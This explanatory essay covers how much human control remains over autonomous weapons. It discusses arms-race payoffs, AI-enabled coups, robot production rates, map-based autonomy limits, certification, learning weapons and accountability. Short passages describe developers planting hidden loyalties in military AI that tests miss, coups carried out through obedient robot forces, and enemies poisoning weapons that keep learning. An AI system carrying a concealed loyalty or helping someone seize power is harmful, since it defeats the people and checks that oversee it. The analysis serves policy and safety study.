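While the weapons are unreliable, each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back gives a payoff of 3 and automating gives 2. If the rival automates, holding back gives 0 and automating gives 1. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for automation, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half.

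Better weapons raise the reward for automating alone from 2 to 4. Each country then does better by automating, no matter what the other does, so both automate and get 1, although both would have got 3 from restraint. This happens once the reward for automating alone exceeds the 3 that each gets from mutual restraint. More reliable software could therefore reduce the mistakes in each strike and still end the restraint that kept people in control.

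The game leaves out verification. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once had to tell a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. They did it by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable test, so a country might automate because it wrongly believed its rival had. Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about their systems without agreeing to limit them.

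Real countries also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they play the game every year with the better weapons, and a country that catches its rival automating will automate in every later year. Cheating then yields 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, compared with 3 a year for restraint. If a country values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, restraint is the better choice as long as *d* is at least one third. But if cheating goes unnoticed for five years, *d* has to be at least about 0.8. Poor verification weakens the threat of retaliation that could otherwise sustain an agreement.

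The payoffs could also be different. Fibre-optic drones, for example, reduce the disadvantage of restraint against an automated enemy. If they raised the payoff for restraint in that case from 0 to 1.5, and the payoff for automating alone stayed at 2, restraint would be best whatever the rival did. But two countries already at war may value mutual restraint at less than 3. The game also leaves out third countries, partial automation and harm to civilians.

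### When an army needs fewer people

Governments need people to fight for them, which gives soldiers and citizens some power over governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks of this kind that autonomous forces would weaken. A government cannot do too much harm to the population its security forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. The security forces can also refuse particular orders.

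Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to drive the change, and they give no date for it. They also argue that if AI produced most of a country's wealth, its government would depend less on taxing people's work and might listen to them less, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. This outcome is not inevitable, though. Norway has a great deal of oil money and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil.

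Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a more sudden danger. Anyone planning a military coup today has to persuade soldiers to join. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army stayed out, so a plotter would not need a fully automated army. Suppose a coup takes three battalions of 600 soldiers each. If one person could operate machines that replaced 30 soldiers, the plotter would need 60 willing people instead of 1,800, and with fully autonomous machines might need nobody else.

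The plotter would still have to gain control of the machines. Designers might make them obey a single leader, or a developer might give them a hidden loyalty that tests do not detect. The plotter could also hack them or secretly build a new force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

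Such robots might pass many of the tests for human control over weapons, because a well-informed person could choose every target and stop any attack. The danger is that only one person has to agree. Robots that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide, but commanders may not trust software to judge what is legal, and the robots could also refuse legal orders.

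Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. Dividing command looks like the safer of its proposals, because it does not depend on software recognising a coup. But it may be hard to persuade a head of state who is also commander-in-chief to accept it.

The danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report. Forethought said many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The danger also depends on robots that can operate without the technicians they need now, since those technicians could refuse to help.

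### How fast robots could multiply

Binder asks what would happen if AI could do all human cognitive work and operate robots. Building more factories now achieves little without more workers to staff them, but an automated economy could manufacture its workers. Binder calculates from US government data on purchases between 402 industries in 2017 that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

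At that rate, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons, and a small country with enough machines could have more firepower than a populous one. Binder thinks agreements to hold back would fail because at least one country would want the wealth. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses even faster growth, with output doubling every week, and whether authoritarian states might have an advantage.

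Binder does not say when this would begin and writes that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Even then, overall production would take several years to double the first time, because there would be so few robots at the start.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with 16 million drones. If humanoids became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. New factories take time to build, and the world currently makes enough precision gearing for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

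Drones have fewer such bottlenecks, and Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the same date. Their estimates assume human managers and leave out robots that build other robots, so they do not contradict Binder's later growth rates. The estimates suggest that armies will have many machines that can run autonomous software long before they have many robot infantry. If target recognition became good enough, armies could add it to drones they already know how to mass-produce.

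### Which limits are likely to ease first

| Limit | Who expects it to weaken | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones need a link to a pilot | McAuliffe | Within a few years | Drones already in use |
| Robots need drivers on supply runs | Takagama, in Kurir | 6 to 12 months | The maker's own estimate |
| People choose targets for networks of drones | Bondar and Mande | "Soon" | Software that already coordinates drones |
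| Combat waits for human decisions | Scharre, in Rodriguez's interview | Several decades | Missile defence and stock trading |
| Governments need willing soldiers | Kulveit and colleagues, Forethought | No firm date | History and scenarios |

Drones' need for a link to a pilot will probably weaken first. Even the sceptical Ukrainian specialists expect software to take over when the link fails, and armies already use drones that can operate without one. One operator will probably also supervise more drones, which requires better flying software but no change in who approves an attack. Takagama's date for ground robots is less convincing, because rough ground remains hard for robots to judge and the forecast comes from a company selling the solution.

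Writers disagree mainly about target selection. Bondar and Mande expect software to take it over soon, while Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the need for human judgement to grow. Both could happen if software chose routine military targets and people spent more time on the doubtful ones. But nobody in this debate has shown that software can reliably tell which targets are doubtful.

Scharre's estimate of several decades may be too long, since it predates the progress in AI during 2026. But he expects change to be slow partly because armies are cautious and learn what works only by fighting, and better models do not remove that caution. A long war might remove it, and Ukraine's defence ministry could stop requiring a person to verify targets long before the software is good enough to replace that person.

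## Control through limits set before launch

Even when no person approves each strike, people can still decide beforehand where a weapon may attack, for how long and against what. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these earlier decisions between developers, who choose the training data and design the operator's screen, and commanders, who decide whether to use the weapon and within what limits. The article argues that operators, who can guide, watch and stop the weapon, in some ways have the least control of anyone involved, though public debate tends to treat them as the main safeguard.

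### Carey's map

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a detailed way to set limits. Carey argues that approving each strike requires a radio link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

Captains of American warships with the Aegis air-defence system already work differently. They choose in advance how automatically the ship will respond to each kind of threat, and do not approve every interception. This is harder with attack drones. A single flight may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground, and jamming may prevent the commander from changing the drone's instructions on the way. Carey therefore ties the instructions to a map:

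1. Testers rate each weapon for each task it might do by itself. A drone might earn a high rating for attacking tanks in open country and a low one for attacking trucks.
2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells and classifies each by its risk, above all to civilians and friendly troops.
3. Each cell gets an autonomy ceiling. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone rated for tanks may find and attack them by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only weapons with a higher rating may choose targets, and a person must directly control any others.
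4. Each permission has a start time and an expiry time.
5. The crew loads the map before launch. The drone then tracks its own position and the time, and changes its behaviour when it crosses a boundary or a permission expires.

Carey describes the last step in two ways. In one passage the drone adopts the rules of the cell it is entering, and in another it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. The two descriptions are consistent if the restrictive mode is a fallback for wherever the drone has no valid permission. This fallback has an advantage over the industrial rule that a missing signal means "stop", because a jammer cannot trigger it just by cutting the link.

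But Carey does not explain what an armed drone should do in its most restrictive mode. If that mode requires human approval and the link is down, the drone cannot attack. It has to fly home, land or crash, and a crash in a village is still dangerous if the drone's warhead is live.

### A navigation error near a hospital

When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position by measuring its own movements, but small errors add up. Carey says that engineers can measure this drift and that a weapon should not operate autonomously in a cell that requires more accuracy than the weapon has.

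Suppose the drift is 2 per cent of the distance flown. After 10 km, the drone may be 200 metres from its estimated position. Its estimated position could be just outside the hospital's cell when the drone is about 200 metres inside. The boundary therefore has to be at least 200 metres outside the area the commander wants to protect.

Such margins use up a lot of ground. For a square hospital compound 200 metres across, they would work out like this:

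| Distance flown | Drift at 2% | Width of the restricted square | Size compared with the compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 m | 400 m | 4 times |
| 10 km | 200 m | 600 m | 9 times |
| 30 km | 600 m | 1,400 m | 49 times |

In a town with several schools and clinics, the restricted squares would overlap and leave little room for autonomous attacks. A drone could reduce this overlap by correcting its position, using its camera to compare the terrain with stored pictures. If it did this 2 km before the hospital, the drift from there would be only 40 metres, plus any error in the correction.

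The margin also has to be larger if 2 per cent is a typical error and not the maximum. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 metres, about one drone in six will be more than 200 metres off in the direction of the hospital. About one in 700 will exceed a margin of 600 metres.

Even a drone that knows its exact position could attack a target on the wrong side of a boundary. Some recognition software works at a range of 1 km, so a drone flying legally over a field might pick out a truck in a nearby hospital's car park. The boundary has to apply to the target's position as well as the drone's, and the drone's estimate of its distance from the target adds another error. Commanders also have to allow for the reach of the explosion.

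### When civilians enter after launch

Suppose a commander classifies a stretch of road as empty and allows attacks on military trucks there from 14:00 to 15:00. A drone with no radio link takes off at 14:05. At 14:20, a family fleeing the fighting drives a lorry onto that stretch. Even if the commander sees them in another drone's video and changes the map at once, the change protects them only from drones that have not yet taken off. Until 15:00, the family depends on the first drone's software recognising that their lorry is not military.

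Shorter permissions reduce this risk. If civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every five hours on average, the chance that at least one enters during a permission lasting *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/5), or about 18 per cent for an hour and 5 per cent for 15 minutes. But civilians in a war do not arrive at random. Shelling or an evacuation order can fill an empty road within minutes, so the calculation is most misleading when people are fleeing.

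The ICRC says commanders must allow for any change they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. If they send a weapon against troop carriers where they should expect civilian vehicles to set it off, the attack is indiscriminate. It also says that instructions given in advance are not a sufficient precaution alone, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. If a fibre-optic drone could do the same job, the law may require the commander to use it. These duties are a serious objection to sending drones without a link over a road that refugees might use, but they matter much less if the targets are tanks and the civilians have already left.

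### Commanding a machine

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability and weaken legal protections for civilians. An earlier Human Rights Watch report, quoted by the philosopher Wood (2026), says people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", a standard by which a commander drawing cells on a map is too removed from each attack.

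Carey answers that commanders should be responsible for decisions they really make, with enough time and information. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and say "control" is the wrong aim. They start from mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them work out how. To the objection that commanders would be too distant, they reply that armies already delegate decisions this way, and that a weapon needing constant supervision depends on a radio link the enemy can attack.

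A fictional robot vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier illustrates control through limits set before launch. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves the detour while it is under way.

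Losing the link therefore gives this vehicle more freedom, whereas Carey's fallback would give it less. The extra freedom makes sense for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient. It would be dangerous in an attack drone, which might hit a target outside its permission because doing so would serve its mission. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within certified bounds, but in their example the machine exceeds a limit its commander has just set. An army using this approach would have to specify which limits a machine may never exceed, and these should include limits on what it may attack.

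The comparison with human subordinates also has a weakness. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and may face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that mutual trust does not carry over to machines.

### Weapons as an extension of the user's will

Wood argues that people can control a weapon even when nobody can reach it after launch. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the room without adjusting the heating all day. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and sends a weapon that does so, has likewise carried out their own intention. An analyst who formally approves every strike but simply defers to a decision-support system has handed over the decision, so a person out of the loop may have more control than one in it.

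Soldiers can also choose limits that compensate for a weapon's weaknesses. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon whose radar, sound and vibration sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They could add a camera and require all the sensors to agree. These precautions depend on local knowledge, and a commander who doesn't know that a road crew works at night may send the weapon to the wrong place.

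Wood answers the objection about distance by pointing out that soldiers already use anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch. Greater distance in space or time requires more precautions, but does not by itself remove control. This argument about control is convincing, but it does not show that the precautions will be good enough. An artillery shell lands within minutes where somebody aimed it, while a drone may search for an hour and choose among vehicles nobody has seen.

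Wood is also not quite consistent about how much control requires. In one passage, Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is just using it negligently. Elsewhere, Wood says that users must understand a weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. If blind firing counts, "meaningful human control" excludes almost nothing, much like the British promise of "human control" that Article 36 criticised. Wood's account is useful as a safeguard because it requires users to foresee the results. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith.

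### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, wants to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". In Technology and Society, she describes two certificates. For the first, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. For the second, the weapon must pass her better-than-human test for that kind of target and have demonstrated safeguards against hacking.

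Cummings answers the objection about distance by arguing that the people closest to a strike are often badly placed to judge it. A pilot releasing a bomb has to position the aircraft, watch for enemy missiles and manage fear at the same time. Even a person paying perfect attention takes about half a second to see a problem and react. A team with lawyers can decide more carefully days earlier, although it can also get the target wrong, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows.

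The second certificate is the difficult one. Cummings admitted in 2019 that engineers did not know how to test learning-based vision systems for every error they might make, and the international standards in the proposal did not exist.

### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC doubts that commanders can judge the legality of strikes in advance unless there are strict limits on the targets, area, duration and number of strikes. It proposes two bans, one of which would cover unpredictable weapons, defined as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

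The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests largely on how quickly a person's status can change. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The experts' draft of July 2026 contained no such ban. It also no longer included an earlier provision limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The status of other objects can change, as when a bus carries troops in the morning and civilians in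 the afternoon.

The ICRC and Carey could agree about a drone hunting tanks in an empty cell for 15 minutes, but they would disagree about the hospital cell, where Carey would let a weapon with a high enough rating choose its own targets. Carey also sets no general ban on targeting people.

Carey and the ICRC also draw different lessons from landmines. Carey cites declared minefields as evidence that armies already know how to restrict weapons by place. The ICRC points out that states used treaties in 1980 and 1996 to try to make mines safer through measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active. Most states found these measures inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned those mines in 1997. A drone with an hour's battery is much easier to limit in time than a mine that can lie in the ground for decades. But a fence also warns civilians to keep out, while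 Carey's cells appear only on military maps, so civilians can't tell which roads are dangerous.

### Testing, records and deactivation

Carey's ratings would take a lot of testing. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate in those conditions is below 1 per cent. Testing five types of target in four landscapes and three kinds of weather gives 60 combinations, and reaching that confidence for each would take 18,000 trials without a mistake. An army would probably test fewer combinations and assume the results carry over to the others. The certificate should state those assumptions so that a commander doesn't rely on tests done in summer when using the weapon in snow.

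Keeping records is easier. Under Carey's scheme, every boundary has a named author, a time and an expiry. Headquarters could also record the evidence behind each classification and the version of the map and software on each drone. Because these records stay on the ground, they survive jamming and the drone's explosion. They would show what the drone was permitted to do, but not what its camera recorded just before it attacked.

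Recalling a drone requires a working link, but a timer can disarm it without one. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon, intervene and deactivate it. A weapon that does not allow this would have to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off. A 1907 treaty already required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Over a populated area, a drone that disarms itself would usually be safer than one that explodes when its time runs out.

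### Weapons that keep learning

A certificate describes a weapon as it was when testers examined it. Most AI systems stay the same after training, but some can keep learning in use. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) proposes one such model for robots in defence and other critical work. After deployment, the model stores successfully handled cases that differ slightly from its training, without an operator labelling them. It can only extend skills it already has.

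A drone that destroys a truck cannot determine from the explosion whether the truck was a lawful target, whereas a robot that clears rubble can often detect whether it has succeeded. If the drone counted every hit as a success, one mistake could make the next more likely.

Learning new tasks also often makes models worse at old ones, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The paper adds that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour by accident or because someone has fed it misleading data. An enemy in war has strong reason to mislead a weapon that is still learning, and Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad writing in Homeland Security News Wire, lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to do it.

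Suppose testers certify a drone that mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for military vehicles. The drone then learns from a week of fighting in which the enemy hides tanks under farm tarpaulins, and it now mistakes 10 per cent of tractors for them. The certified error rate no longer applies because the software has changed since it was tested. If 1,000 drones each learned from their own flights, testers would have 1,000 versions to test.

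The ICRC says a state must carry out a new legal review when learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets. It thinks a weapon would probably be unlawful in any use if its behaviour can change unpredictably during an attack. Wood defends weapons that nobody can supervise, but also excludes weapons that learn in the field from that defence.

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the software unchanged during a mission and retraining it between missions, as Ukrainian teams do. But every retrained version needs testing. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) points out that a defence system that must be recertified from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. It recommends updating the safety evidence as each component changes, using methods so far proven only in civilian settings. An army could run every version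 through a fixed set of tests that includes the cases earlier versions got wrong, and save the full review for larger changes. A change that looks small can still affect how the software classifies tractors, so those tests should always include civilian vehicles.

### Who answers for one mistaken strike

Suppose a drone without a link destroys a farm lorry in a cell where it had permission to attack military trucks, and the driver dies. Investigators could examine each person's part:

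| Person | Decision | Finding that would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Chose the training images | Knew there were too few farm lorries and told nobody |
| Certifier | Approved the drone for farmland | Tested it only where there were no farm vehicles |
| Commander | Classified the cell as empty | Relied on a picture taken three days earlier |
| Operator | Loaded the map and launched the drone | Loaded the previous day's map |

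Several of these findings could be true at once. Carey's records would help most with the commander and the operator, because they show who classified the cell and which map the drone carried. The developer might face few consequences in the United States. According to Cummings, manufacturers of military weapons are legally protected there from claims over battlefield accidents. Cummings would end that protection for autonomous weapons.

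If a weapon hits a lorry by mistake and kills the driver, blame is harder to assign when everyone involved was careful. The training images may have been good, the tests honestly conducted and the map current, and the strike may have been one of the few errors the weapon's certificate allowed for. Campaigners worry about this accountability gap, in which a weapon kills someone unlawfully targeted but no individual has done anything clearly blameworthy. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's use, so responsibility never disappears. That chain shows that people were involved, but not that any of them deserves punishment. They would also hold the military unit accountable as a team, which could leave the driver's family with nobody who has to answer to them, even though many people contributed to the death.

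The table leaves out whoever set the acceptable error rate. That person accepted in advance that deaths like this would happen, and should have to defend that rate publicly. Carey adds that legal obligations remain with the state as well as the commander. The state could compensate the family without proof that any individual was negligent.

### Which limits work without a radio link

| Proposal | Without a link | What it depends on |
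|---|---|---|
| Carey's map | Works if navigation errors stay within the margins | Honest ratings and current information |
| Meaningful human command | The machine can act but not ask for guidance | Certified behaviour and an order the machine interprets correctly |
| Wood's limits on use | Work once the user has set them | Competent users acting in good faith |
| Cummings's certification | Works, because people certify before launch | Honest tests and agreed standards |
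| The ICRC's two bans | Work, because they exclude some weapons altogether | States obeying them, and outside inspection |
| Supervision and recall | Fail | A link and an attentive operator |
| Timed deactivation | Works | A reliable timer and disarming mechanism |

Most of the proposals that still work when communications are jammed depend on someone describing the weapon truthfully. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about manufacturers' descriptions. UN experts reported that in 2020 forces affiliated with Libya's government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, to attack militias autonomously. Its manufacturer replied that an operator fully carries out the drone's missions, but before the UN report it had advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes. A company that wants to sell a weapon and an army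 that wants it quickly both have reasons to accept a generous rating, so whoever certifies the weapon should be independent of both.

Outside inspectors could check some limits more easily than others. With access to a drone's software, they might find out whether its developers had trained it to recognise people. Ukrainian officials could read the target types on the unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia in this way. Such checks could help enforce a ban on targeting people, though a later update could add people as a target type. Carey's map would be much harder to inspect, because it shows where an army plans to attack. Inspectors would probably see it only after the fighting, if the army had kept it.
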